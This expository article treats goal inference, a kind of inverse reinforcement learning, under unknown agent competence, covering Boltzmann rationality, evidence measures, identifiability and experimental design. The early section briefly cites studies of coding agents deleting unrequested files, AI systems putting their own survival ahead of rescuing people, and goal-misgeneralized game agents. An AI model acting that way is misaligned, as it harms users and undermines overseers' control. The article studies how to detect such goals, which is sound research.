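# Unknown rationality, planning depth and skill in experiments that tell an agent's goals apart

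## The problem: inferring a goal from an agent of unknown competence

Goal inference means using an agent's behaviour to work out what it is trying to bring about. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by calculating a reward function from a record of behaviour. The reward function scores outcomes and so represents the agent's goal. One action is rarely enough to identify the goal, because many goals fit it. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) give the example of a person who shows a robot how to set a table by putting a vase in the middle. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. An observer who can choose the situations learns more by picking ones in which the possible goals lead to different actions. But the agent's actions also depend on its competence,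 which the observer usually does not know either.

Suppose a program plays a simple platform game. It starts at the left of a level, and somewhere in the level lies a coin. The observer has two goal hypotheses, meaning two candidate statements of what the program is trying to bring about, each written as a utility function. Under goal A the program is trying to collect the coin. Under goal B it is trying to reach the right-hand end of the level. The observer watches one level, and the program runs past the coin and finishes. Goal B explains this at once. Goal A explains it too, if the program plays badly: it mistimed a jump, say, or took a ledge without looking far enough ahead to see that the ledge led away from the coin. (The game is a stripped-down CoinRun, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that mostly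 ignored the coin once it no longer lay at the end.)

The same ambiguity occurs outside games. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents involving AI systems, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misread or forgotten its instructions. The study instructs its classifier to assume a mundane error when uncertain, which reduces false alarms but decides doubtful cases by a default rule rather than by evidence. *ConflictBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems can fail to rescue people, has a judge read the written reasoning behind each failed run and decide whether the system lacked the ability or put its own survival first, so the verdict can be no more reliable than that reasoning.

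People explain an agent's choices by its beliefs and planning as well as its preferences. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), subjects wrote down why an agent had gone to one place to eat rather than another. Some said it liked that place better. Others said that it did not know another shop was open, that it wrongly believed a shop was open, or that it had planned badly for its own temptations.

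### Tests and the choice rule

A test is a situation the observer sets up to make the agent choose, recording what it picks. Every test here offers two options. The utility gap is how much a goal favours option 1 over option 2, so it is negative when the goal favours option 2.

A perfectly competent agent would always take the better option, and one choice would then reveal the sign of the gap. Real agents slip, so most work on goal inference uses the Boltzmann rule, under which better options are more likely without being certain:

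P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × utility gap))

The number β is the agent's rationality. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, however much better one option is, and at high β it nearly always takes the better option. The rule's name comes from statistical physics, where β is the inverse of temperature: a hot system spreads evenly over its possible states, and a cold one settles into the lowest-energy state. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that many earlier studies leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues treat β as a property of the person who chooses, while Brown and colleagues treat it as the observer's confidence in that person's ability. These two readings can give different values of β when the observer is wrong about the agent.

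The rule depends only on the product of β and the utility gap, so choices alone cannot distinguish a strong preference from a high β unless the observer fixes the scale of the utilities, as Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) show in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*. The running example fixes the scale by stating the gaps.

The example uses two kinds of test. In a conflict test, the rival goals favour different options. The coin lies off to one side, and the agent has time either to fetch it (option 1) or to finish the level (option 2). Goal A favours option 1 by a gap of 1, and goal B favours option 2 by 1. In an agreement test, the goals favour the same option. The coin lies at the end of the level, and one path leads there while the other leads into a pit. Both goals favour the safe path (option 1) by a gap of 3. The agent has goal A and β = 2, but the observer knows neither. The table gives the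 share of tests in which this agent, and three others the observer might be facing, would pick option 1.

| Agent | Conflict test | Agreement test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal A, β = 2 (the true agent) | 88% | 99.8% |
| Goal B, β = 2 | 12% | 99.8% |
| Goal A, β = 0.2 | 55% | 65% |
| Goal B, β = 0.2 | 45% | 65% |

Even the true agent, whose goal is the coin and who plays rather well, leaves the coin behind in about one in eight conflict tests. The rates for the two clumsy agents, which have different goals, differ by only ten percentage points. Agreement tests do not separate A from B when the two agents are equally rational, but they separate a competent agent from a clumsy one very well.

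A design is a way of dividing the test budget among the kinds of test, such as using only conflict tests or three conflict tests for every agreement test.

### How much evidence a test gives

The observer weighs a choice by its likelihood ratio, the probability of that choice under goal A divided by its probability under goal B. If the observer takes β to be 2 and the agent picks option 1 in a conflict test, the ratio is 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.4 to 1 in favour of A. Option 2 would favour B by the same ratio. Multiplying the observer's prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds. Ratios from independent tests multiply, so their logarithms add. With β at 2, each choice in a conflict test shifts the natural log of the odds by 2 units, called nats, towards A or B.

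Before running a test, the observer can only calculate the average evidence it will give. If A is true, a conflict test gives +2 nats with probability 0.88 and −2 nats with probability 0.12, so the expected evidence is 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2 = 1.52 nats. This quantity, the expected log-likelihood ratio when one hypothesis is true, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. An agreement test has a divergence of zero here, because each action has the same probability under both goals, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. If the observer knew that β was 2, the best design would be to run only conflict tests.

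Three nats correspond to a ratio of e³, about 20 to 1, which is a common stopping threshold. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives 20 as a conventional threshold for strong evidence and notes that, with even prior odds, a ratio of 20 or more leaves the rival hypothesis a probability of at most 1/21, just under 5%. However, the label depends on the scale. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) compares several scales, and a ratio of 20 counts as "positive" on one and "strong" on another.

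Two conflict tests in the running example give 3.05 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, but no single run of two tests ends at those odds. With probability 78% the agent picks option 1 both times and the odds for A are 55 to 1. With probability 21% the two choices cancel and the odds return to their starting value. In the remaining 1.4% of runs the odds are 55 to 1 for the wrong goal. Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, make the same point about cosmology, where the observer has one universe and cannot repeat the run. A large divergence means that the data strongly favour the true model on average, but it does not determine how often a single data set will favour its rival. They also list the cut-offs that other cosmologists have used, from 1 nat to about 4.6, and find no mathematical reason to prefer any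 of them.

Expected evidence about an agent's goal is also different from uncertainty about what the agent will do. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a grid containing a "jail" square that nobody can leave. One earlier rule for choosing tests asks for a demonstration wherever the expert's next action is hardest to predict. Every action in jail is equally good, so the expert chooses at random there, and the rule sent every query to the jail. Those demonstrations carried no information about the unknown rewards.

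### Competence as a nuisance parameter

In statistics, a nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not what the investigator wants to learn, such as the spread of a measurement when the question is about its average. Nearly all real inference problems have them, according to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, a paper on choosing each observation in light of earlier ones. Here the nuisance parameters are three aspects of the agent's competence. Rationality is β. Planning depth is how many steps ahead the agent considers consequences. Skill is how reliably the agent carries out its choices, and its simplest measure is the lapse rate, the share of choices the agent makes at random regardless of the stakes.

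Boltzmann noise does not imitate the effects of limited planning depth. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people animations of an agent in a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and single-use keys. In one animation the agent heads for the red gem, uses a key on the first door without collecting two other keys it could have reached, and gets stuck at the second door. People named red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never get there. At that moment, an observer model that assumed perfect planning with Boltzmann noise lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem still reachable without a key. A model that allowed for short-sighted plans and mistakes in execution matched people's answers closely, with a correlation of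 0.87 over all 16 animations.

In the running example, β is at first the only unknown besides the goal, but that is enough to undermine the obvious design of running only conflict tests. Suppose the agent picks option 1 in most of them. Someone who favours goal B can reply that the agent has goal B but chooses nearly at random, and picked the coins so often by luck. Agreement tests can rule this out faster than conflict tests, because a random chooser would walk into the pit half the time and the true agent almost never does. Agreement tests can therefore be useful when β is unknown, even though they can't tell the two goals apart when β is known.

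### Two places where the observer assumes a value

An observer who does not know β must still assume a value or a distribution of values for it, both when choosing the tests and when analysing the results. Medical statisticians distinguish the two as the design prior and the analysis prior. In *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* (2019), planners use the design prior to judge a proposed trial and the analysis prior to fit the model once the data are in. The design prior can be as subjective as the planners like, but the analysis prior should be weak, partly because a regulator is unlikely to accept the sponsor's own opinions as evidence. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) makes the same distinction, citing O'Hagan and Stevens (2001).

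A wrong value of β at the design stage leads the observer to plan too many tests or too few. An observer who assumes β = 0.2 expects only 0.02 nats from a conflict test and so plans about 150 of them to reach 3 nats. If the agent's β is really 2, two tests would have been enough. An observer who plans two tests for an agent whose β is really 0.2 ends up with odds close to the initial ones. Neither plan itself distorts the odds, provided that the analysis uses the right β. This follows from the likelihood principle. As *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) states it, Bayesian updating depends only on the observed data and needs no detailed knowledge of the procedure that generated them.

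Assuming the wrong β when analyzing an agent's choices can give a wrong verdict about its goal. Suppose an observer runs conflict tests one at a time and stops as soon as the odds for either goal pass 20 to 1. With the right value, β = 2, one choice gives odds of 7.4 to 1, so the observer needs a lead of two choices and picks the wrong goal in 1.8% of runs. An observer who assumes β = 5 calculates odds of 148 to 1 from a single choice, stops after one test, and picks the wrong goal in 12% of runs, because the agent's ordinary slips are mistaken for strong evidence of another goal. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that once the agent has made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of its true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

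Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with systematic biases and analysed them as if they were merely noisy. The inferences were sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. One agent looked at most four steps ahead and went for a small reward nearby because it could not see a larger one further off. An analyst who assumed this agent was merely noisy would infer that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

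The assumed β matters both in choosing an experiment and in analysing its result. Ghosal and colleagues gave a simulated observer either the right β or a default at each of these stages. The observer could ask a person for a demonstration, a comparison between two routes, or a signal to stop. When the person was very reliable in comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable in demonstrations (β = 0.1), and the default was 1 for everything, the right β mattered more in choosing what to ask. When the default was 10 and the person's true values were all 1 or below, with demonstrations the most reliable, it mattered more in interpreting the answers. An error in the analysis can also do more harm when the observer chooses tests adaptively. In 800 simulated runs in which the assumed prior was always wrong, *Knowing what to know* (2023) found that the wrong prior biased the inference, and that the bias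 was worse with adaptive experiments than with ordinary ones. This does not contradict the likelihood principle, which protects only an observer whose analysis is sound. Many observers use one assumed β for both stages, and most current Bayesian methods of inverse reinforcement learning still require the designer to specify it, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

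Even with careful analysis, then, the observer must choose tests well. But in general nobody can construct the best design for telling two models apart without already knowing which is true and what its parameter values are. *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets* (2017) calls this the crucial problem of the field. Statisticians have four ways around it. The first is to assume a single level of competence, called a nominal value, and compute the best design for it. *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (2015) warns that such designs may be sensitive to wrong values, and works on a second method, averaging over a prior so that the design does well across the levels of competence the observer thinks likely. The third, more cautious method is to choose the design that gives the most evidence at its own least favourable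 level of competence. The fourth is to use some of the tests to measure competence, leaving fewer for telling the goals apart. In the running example, this means deliberately including some agreement tests.

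## How rationality, planning depth and skill change the predicted behaviour

All four methods depend on calculating how likely an agent of a given competence is to make each choice under each goal hypothesis. The Boltzmann rule gives this probability for a single choice with a known utility gap. But most tasks take many steps, and agents differ in how far ahead they look and how reliably they act.

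### Rationality over many steps

When a task has many steps, the worth of an action depends on what the agent does next. Reinforcement learning handles this with the optimal action value, Q*(s, a). This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts perfectly from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The utility gap between two actions is the difference between their Q* values, and the Boltzmann rule becomes

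P(a in s) = exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q*(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b open to the agent. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues treat this as the standard model of a demonstrator.

Mistakes add up over a long task. Suppose five junctions lie between the program and the coin, and one wrong turning loses the coin for good. Under goal A, the right turning is worth 1 more than the wrong one at each junction, so with β = 2 the program takes it 88% of the time and gets through all five junctions only 53% of the time. An observer who records only whether the program reached the coin sees a result close to chance, while one who records every turning can see that the program usually turns the right way.

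The Boltzmann rule describes an agent that makes mistakes but values each action as if it will make none afterwards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also considers the maximal causal entropy policy, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus shrinks as β rises, so the two models nearly agree for competent agents (high β) and differ for clumsy ones (low β). Under the Boltzmann rule, reaching a junction that offers a choice between a coin worth 1 and nothing is worth 1 at any β. Under the entropy model it is worth 1.06 at β = 2 and about 4 at β = 0.2, where most of the value is bonus. At β = 0.2, an agent following the entropy model is therefore more likely to choose the junction than a sure reward of 3. A value of β is hard to interpret unless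 the observer states which model it belongs to.

Adding steps does not separate β from the scale of the utilities. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every Q* by ten, so an agent with β = 0.2 and a coin worth 10 behaves exactly like one with β = 2 and a coin worth 1.

### The goal as a direction, rationality as a length

With one-step choices, this confounding has a simple geometry. Each outcome is described by two features, coins collected and levels finished, and a goal is a list of weights on them, θ, scaled to length 1. Goal A is (1, 0) and goal B is (0, 1). For each test, x is the features of option 1 minus those of option 2. In the conflict test x is (1, −1), and in the agreement test, where the pit is very bad for the agent under either goal, x is (3, 3). The utility gap between the options is θ · x, the sum of each weight times the matching feature difference.

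The Boltzmann rule uses β × (θ · x), which equals w · x, where w = βθ. The direction of w is the agent's goal and its length is the agent's rationality, and choices give information only about w. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) also combines β with the reward weights in a proof.

The true agent of the running example has w = (2, 0). A second, hypothetical agent has w = (3, 1), so it values coins three times as much as finishing and has a β of 3.2. On conflict tests both have log-odds of 2 for the coin, so both fetch it 88% of the time, and no number of these tests can separate them. The agreement test measures w along the other diagonal, so it could separate them in principle, but when the penalty for falling into the pit is large, the agents take the safe path 99.8% and 99.999% of the time. A smaller penalty works much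 better. If it is a sixth as large, x is (0.5, 0.5), and the agents take the safe path 73% and 88% of the time.

Over many steps, Q* includes the agent's best continuation, which depends on the goal, so the gaps no longer grow in proportion to each weight. Rescaling all the rewards still rescales Q*, so length keeps its meaning.

It also fails when an agent overlooks some features more than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models people demonstrating a task to a robot and gives each feature its own β. The likelihood then contains only the product of each feature's β and its weight, so someone who never notices the coins acts just like someone who does not value them. A lack of competence therefore changes the vector's direction as well as shortening it. The remedy is to collect a second set of demonstrations in which the person is told to attend to particular features. The model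 lets β differ between the two sets but keeps the reward the same, so a change in behaviour between them suggests a change in attention rather than a new goal.

### Planning depth

A depth-limited planner with depth n adds up the rewards it can reach within n steps, takes the first action of the best plan, and then plans again from wherever it lands. Its action values come from a short recursion. Q₀(s, a) is the immediate reward, and

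Qₙ(s, a) = immediate reward + expected value of the best Qₙ₋₁ in the next situation

Replacing Q* with Qₙ in the Boltzmann rule gives an agent that is noisy and short-sighted. Qₙ leaves out rewards more than n steps away, so changing the size of such a reward doesn't change the agent's choice probabilities.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) treats a depth limit as a discount function, which sets how much weight a reward gets when it arrives after t steps. A depth limit gives weight 1 up to step n and 0 afterwards. Exponential discounting, the usual assumption, gives weight γ^t for some γ no greater than 1, and hyperbolic discounting, which fits people better, gives 1/(1 + kt).

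These functions predict different behaviour at the same fork. In the table, an agent with goal A and β = 2 chooses between a route to the coin and an empty route, and cannot turn back. One version of the agent looks four steps ahead, and the other discounts by 0.8 per step.

| Coin | Takes the coin's route, depth 4 | Takes the coin's route, discount 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps away, worth 1 | 88% | 69% |
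| 5 steps away, worth 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 8 steps away, worth 1 | 50% | 58% |
| 8 steps away, worth 10 | 50% | 97% |

Raising the value of a distant coin makes the discounting agent more likely to choose it, but the depth-limited agent still chooses at random. Moving the coin one step nearer can raise the depth-limited agent's probability of choosing it from 50% to 88%. An observer who suspects a short planning horizon should therefore vary the coin's distance, because raising only its value would make the agent look indifferent to it.

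Only exponential discounting keeps an agent's preferences consistent as time passes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym, where buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the results afterwards gives 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so buying looks worthwhile. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and it would now prefer to go home. Agents with these same rewards and discounting can behave differently, depending on how they treat this change in preference. A resolute agent sticks to the plan, a naïve one buys the membership but never exercises, and a sophisticated one foresees the change and doesn't buy.

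The starting point of a test can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the options the test offers. In the gym example, an agent that looks only one step past its current action never buys a membership, because it counts the price and the exercise (−17) but not the later benefit of 30. If the same agent starts inside the gym with a membership already paid for, it exercises, because it now counts both the exercise and the benefit (−16 + 30).

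Skalse and Abate also prove that a wrong discount function can mislead an observer who has unlimited data. Suppose the observer infers a reward from an agent with one discount function and uses it to predict behaviour under another. Unless the two functions agree at every delay the environment allows, there is some environment in which the inferred reward fits everything the agent did but gives wrong predictions. A second theorem extends this to almost every environment with a bounded number of steps, but only if the two functions differ in the weight of the next step relative to the present. It applies when the observer mistakes a depth limit for discounting, but not when the observer gets the depth itself wrong, because depth 4 and depth 8 both give the next step full weight. Only the first theorem covers that mistake, so the harm depends on where the rewards lie.

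Ghosal and colleagues used simulations to show that a very short-sighted agent reveals little about its reward. They gave agents a discount factor of 0.1, so that a reward two steps away had a hundredth of its value, and compared the agents' behaviour with a Boltzmann model's predictions under many candidate rewards. All the candidates fitted closely and about equally well, so a good fit did not show that the observer had found the right reward.

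### Lapses and execution errors

An agent can have the right goal, plan far enough and still do the wrong thing. The simplest way to model this is to add a lapse rate λ to the Boltzmann rule:

P(option 1) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−β × utility gap))

An agent with lapse rate λ takes the better option at most 1 − λ/2 of the time, however large the gap between the options. With a lapse rate of 10%, the maximum is 95%. The table gives the share of tests in which each of three agents takes the better option.

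| Agent | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, no lapses | 55% | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |
| β = 2, lapse rate 10% | 54% | 71% | 84% | 94.8% |
| β = 1.68, no lapses | 54% | 70% | 84% | 99.4% |

An observer who ran only tests with a gap of 1 could not tell the lapsing agent from the one with a lower β. Reaching an expected 3 nats of evidence would take more than 13,000 tests with a gap of 0.5, but only about 47 with a gap of 3. The larger gap makes the test easy, and a merely noisy agent almost never errs on an easy test, so nearly every error is a lapse.

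Easy tests are poor at measuring β itself, for the same reason. The usual yardstick is Fisher information, which indicates how precisely a choice can pin down a parameter. For one choice without lapses, the information about β is

gap² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the better option. With a tiny gap the first factor is close to zero, because the agent picks almost at random whatever its β. With a huge gap p is close to 1 and the last factor vanishes, because the agent is almost always right whatever its β. The maximum lies where β × gap is about 2.4, and there the agent takes the better option 92% of the time. For β = 2 that means a gap of 1.2. A gap of 3 gives a fifth of the maximum and a gap of 0.1 about a fiftieth.

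Easy agreement tests can still rule out a nearly random chooser. A gap of 3 quickly separates β = 2 from β = 0.2, but it barely separates β = 2 from β = 3. The observer also needs a rough idea of β to know which gaps are middling, and β is unknown to begin with.

Execution errors differ from lapses in that the agent chooses the right action but fails to carry it out, as when the program aims for the ledge and mistimes the jump. If either option turns into the other with the same probability s, the effect is identical to a lapse rate of 2s, and an observer cannot tell the two apart from the choices. Usually, though, one option is harder to carry out. Suppose the coin lies behind a jump that fails 30% of the time, and a failed jump drops the program onto the path to the exit. An agent with goal A and β = 2 tries for the coin in 88% of tests and gets it in 62%. An observer who records only where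 the program ends up, and doesn't allow for failed jumps, would estimate β at about 0.5. An observer who records the attempts would estimate β correctly.

An agent may also plan around its own chance of slipping. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated agents in a grid where any move could fail and push the agent sideways. An overconfident agent, which underestimated the chance of slipping, took the shortest route past squares with large penalties. An underconfident one made a long detour around them. The two agents had the same goal and the same chance of slipping, and differed only in how likely they thought a slip was. An observer who ignored this difference would mistake the detour for a stronger dislike of the penalties.

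### What unlimited data leave open

Even if an observer could watch forever, learn the exact probability of every action in every situation, and know the agent's β and discounting, more than one reward function would still fit. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which reward functions fit under several models of behaviour. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, two rewards predict the same behaviour when one can be turned into the other through two kinds of change.

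One of them is potential shaping, which assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), with zero for situations that end the game, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward whenever it moves from s to s′. Along any route the added rewards cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation. The utility of every route from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the gaps between routes stay the same. For example, a program that earns points for each step towards a coin and loses them on arrival behaves like one that values only the coin.

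The other is S′-redistribution, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If a jump lands on either of two ledges with equal chance, an agent that gets 2 on the upper ledge and 0 on the lower one behaves like an agent that gets 1 on each. Rewards for outcomes that cannot happen may take any value.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For maximum-entropy agents, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula that takes the observed behaviour and any assignment of values to situations, and returns a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, so there is one such reward for every assignment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite to continuous sets of situations and actions, and adds that rewards explaining the same behaviour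 may also differ on events that never occur under the agent's policy.

This matters only when the observer wants to predict the agent in a changed environment. If the jump now always lands on the lower ledge, an agent that gets a reward of 0 there stops jumping, while one that gets 1 continues. Changing where actions lead can therefore separate rewards that could not be separated by watching the agent in the original environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that links economists' models of choice with inverse reinforcement learning, reports a 2022 proof that a reward inferred from sufficiently different environments transfers to new ones even when the observer cannot fully identify it. The condition is that the environments' transition matrices, which list where each action leads, are linearly independent.

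### When the planner is unknown too

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function and a planner, which is any function that takes a reward and returns a way of behaving. Rationality, planning depth and skill are all parts of the planner. The observer sees only the behaviour and tries to infer both the reward function and the planner.

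Their first theorem is that any reward fits any behaviour, because one can choose a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour. They also list three trivial pairs of planner and reward that fit every agent. In the first, the agent values nothing and follows its habits. In the second, it values doing exactly what it does and greedily takes the option it values most at each moment. In the third, it dislikes doing what it does and perversely takes the option it values least. More generally, if a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward. For example, a program that seeks coins competently behaves the same as one that hates coins and always chooses what is worst by its own values. In the Boltzmann rule, this amounts to changing the sign of both β and the utility gap.

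Varying the environment resolves the ambiguity from S′-redistribution, but it does not necessarily resolve this one, because the planner can be perverse in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual preference for the simplest explanation does not work either. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward yields the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The trivial pairs need only that description and a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest. A sensible pair must also record which actions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to make it longer.

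That last step is the weak one. A sensible pair contains more information than the behaviour, but it need not take longer to write down. The laws of physics and a starting state also contain more information than the history of events, because they determine what would have happened under other conditions, yet they may still be the shortest description of that history. If the shortest program for an agent's behaviour computes it from a goal and a planner, the trivial pairs are slightly longer than the sensible one, and choosing the simplest gives the right answer. The argument about opposites is harder to answer. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few instructions, and whether the reversed pair is slightly longer or shorter depends on the programming language.

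In practice, observers avoid the problem by making reasonable assumptions that no data could have supplied. They require β to be positive, which rules out the perverse planners. This does not rule out the greedy pair, which is an agent with depth zero and a high β. That pair is excluded because observers consider only a short list of goals, and "doing whatever it does" is not on the list.

Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and look for assumptions strong enough to get around it. They assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments, and also either that it is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward on some tasks. In their experiments, on random 14 by 14 grids with seven reward squares, a neural network learned the agent's planner while the rewards were inferred. The score was the reward obtained by acting on the inferred goal, as a percentage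 of the maximum. When the network started as an optimal planner, the average score over twelve kinds of agent was 86%. Without this starting point it was 3%, about what one would expect if the method were as likely to infer the opposite of the agent's goal as the goal itself.

### What a wrong β does to the inferred goal

Overestimating β has a different effect from underestimating it, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent has goal A and a β of 1, and an observer compares goal A with a third hypothesis, goal C, under which coins are worth nothing and the agent has no preference between the two options. In ten tests with a gap of 1, the agent takes the coin seven times, which is typical for it. The odds of A against C depend on the β the observer assumes.

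| Assumed β | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 to 1 for goal A |
| 1 (correct) | 2.2 to 1 for goal A |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 for goal C |
| 5 | about 3,400 to 1 for goal C |

Halving the assumed β does almost no harm here, but doubling it reverses the conclusion. An observer who assumes β = 5 expects a coin-seeking agent to leave the coin behind about once in 150 tests, and so would treat three omissions in ten tests as overwhelming evidence that the agent has no interest in coins.

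Shah and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their grids. When the agent was Boltzmann-rational and the observer assumed it was optimal, which amounts to an infinite β, acting on the inferred reward earned 8.5% of the maximum, against 90.7% with the right model. When the agent was optimal and the observer assumed Boltzmann noise, the score was 73.9%, against 87.3% with the right model. An exact planner with the same wrong assumption as in the first case scored 8.7%, so the neural network did not cause the low score. Learning the planner was more robust, averaging 89.5% over all twelve agents when the observer knew the rewards on some tasks. But the network only approximated planning, which offset much of the benefit of this flexibility. For an optimal agent it scored 86.9%, while an exact planner with the right assumption scored 98.1%.

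Ghosal and colleagues tested a less demanding remedy, measuring β first. They had simulated people pursue four known rewards, giving five answers for each, and chose the β that made those answers most likely. They then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more answers. This worked nearly as well as using the true β, and much better than using the default of 1 when the people were noisier than that default assumes. Two further results explain why a low guess for β is safer. If the agent never errs, its true reward is among the best-fitting rewards at any assumed β, so a low guess does not rule it out. And the higher the assumed β, the more the observer's belief concentrates on a few rewards, whether or not they are the right ones.

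Measuring β helped less when the agent's mistakes were systematic. Ghosal and colleagues simulated agents that were short-sighted, agents that gave most weight to the most intense moments, and agents that overrated or underrated the chance of good outcomes. Measuring β improved the inference for the first two kinds but not the third, and an observer with the correct model of the bias often did far better still. Their small study of seven real users also found that the benefit varied. Each person demonstrated routes through a grid using slippery controls and also chose between pairs of routes. Measuring β improved the inference from demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, where people were nearly always right. The slippery controls caused execution errors, and the fitted β included their effect.

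Bajgar and colleagues checked this more systematically. They took four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and tested every pairing of the demonstrator's true β with the observer's assumed β, using 30 random seeds and 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured how much probability the learned model gave to the truly best action, compared with the demonstrator. With few demonstrations, assuming a β below the true one gave the best results, and overall a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. Two rewards can predict the same actions, so this measure does not directly show how often the observer had the wrong goal.

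Underestimating β is a problem when the assumed value also determines how many tests to run, as the plan for 150 conflict tests showed. Estimating β together with the reward would avoid having to choose β in advance, and Bajgar and colleagues name this as a direction for future work. Some methods for several demonstrators already do this, but the standard baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes each demonstrator's β before fitting the reward, for instance from a declared level of suboptimality. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method estimates the shared reward together with each demonstrator's β and bias, a mistaken view of the reward that is added to the true one. The method lowers a demonstrator's β when the model's own behaviour would earn more reward than the demonstrations did, and it gives demonstrators with a low β less influence on the shared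 reward.

For a single demonstrator, the bias and the true reward are added together, so we can't tell from that person's behaviour whether they have a mistaken view of the goal or a different goal. Several demonstrators help only because the model assumes that they share one reward. Even then, Beliaev and Pedarsani prove only that the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards, so others may fit equally well.

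## Choosing tests at one assumed level of competence

Statisticians call a design computed for one assumed parameter value locally optimal, because it is the best design only if that value is right. The figure of 1.52 nats for a conflict test has a further weakness because it measures the evidence against an agent with goal B and a β of exactly 2. A better criterion would count only the evidence that remains however competent the agent with goal B is.

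### The discrimination value

Atkinson and Fedorov proposed such a criterion, the T-criterion, in 1975 for experiments that measure a quantity at settings the experimenter chooses. They take one of two models as true and give its parameters nominal values. For any design, they choose the other model's parameters so that its predictions come as close as possible to the true model's. The T-criterion is the average squared difference that remains, and a T-optimal design maximizes it. *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets* describes this as a mixture of two methods, because it uses guessed parameters for the true model but the least favourable parameters for the rival.

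In *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?*, De Boi and Van Soom (2026) describe an experimenter who wants to know whether a relation is straight or curved and takes all 40 measurements at the two ends of the range. A straight line can pass through any two averages, so the T-criterion is zero however strong the curve is. A standard test of the straight line then rejects it in only 5% of experiments, its false alarm rate. If the experimenter moves four measurements to the middle, the same test detects a fairly modest curve 68% of the time.

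Squared differences suit measurements with normally distributed errors, but the program in the platform game only chooses between two options. López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007), in *An optimal experimental design criterion for discriminating between non-normal models*, replaced the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which works for any kind of data. When the errors are normal with the same variance under both models, the divergence is proportional to the squared difference, so the two criteria lead to the same designs.

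For choices, the discrimination value T is the expected evidence per test, in nats, against goal B after the observer has given goal B the most favourable competence:

T = minimum over β_B ≥ 0 of [share of conflict tests × K_conflict(β_B) + share of agreement tests × K_agreement(β_B)]

Here β_B is the rationality of an agent with goal B, and each K is the divergence for one kind of test. The minimum is over a single β_B for the whole design, because an agent with goal B would have the same β in every test.

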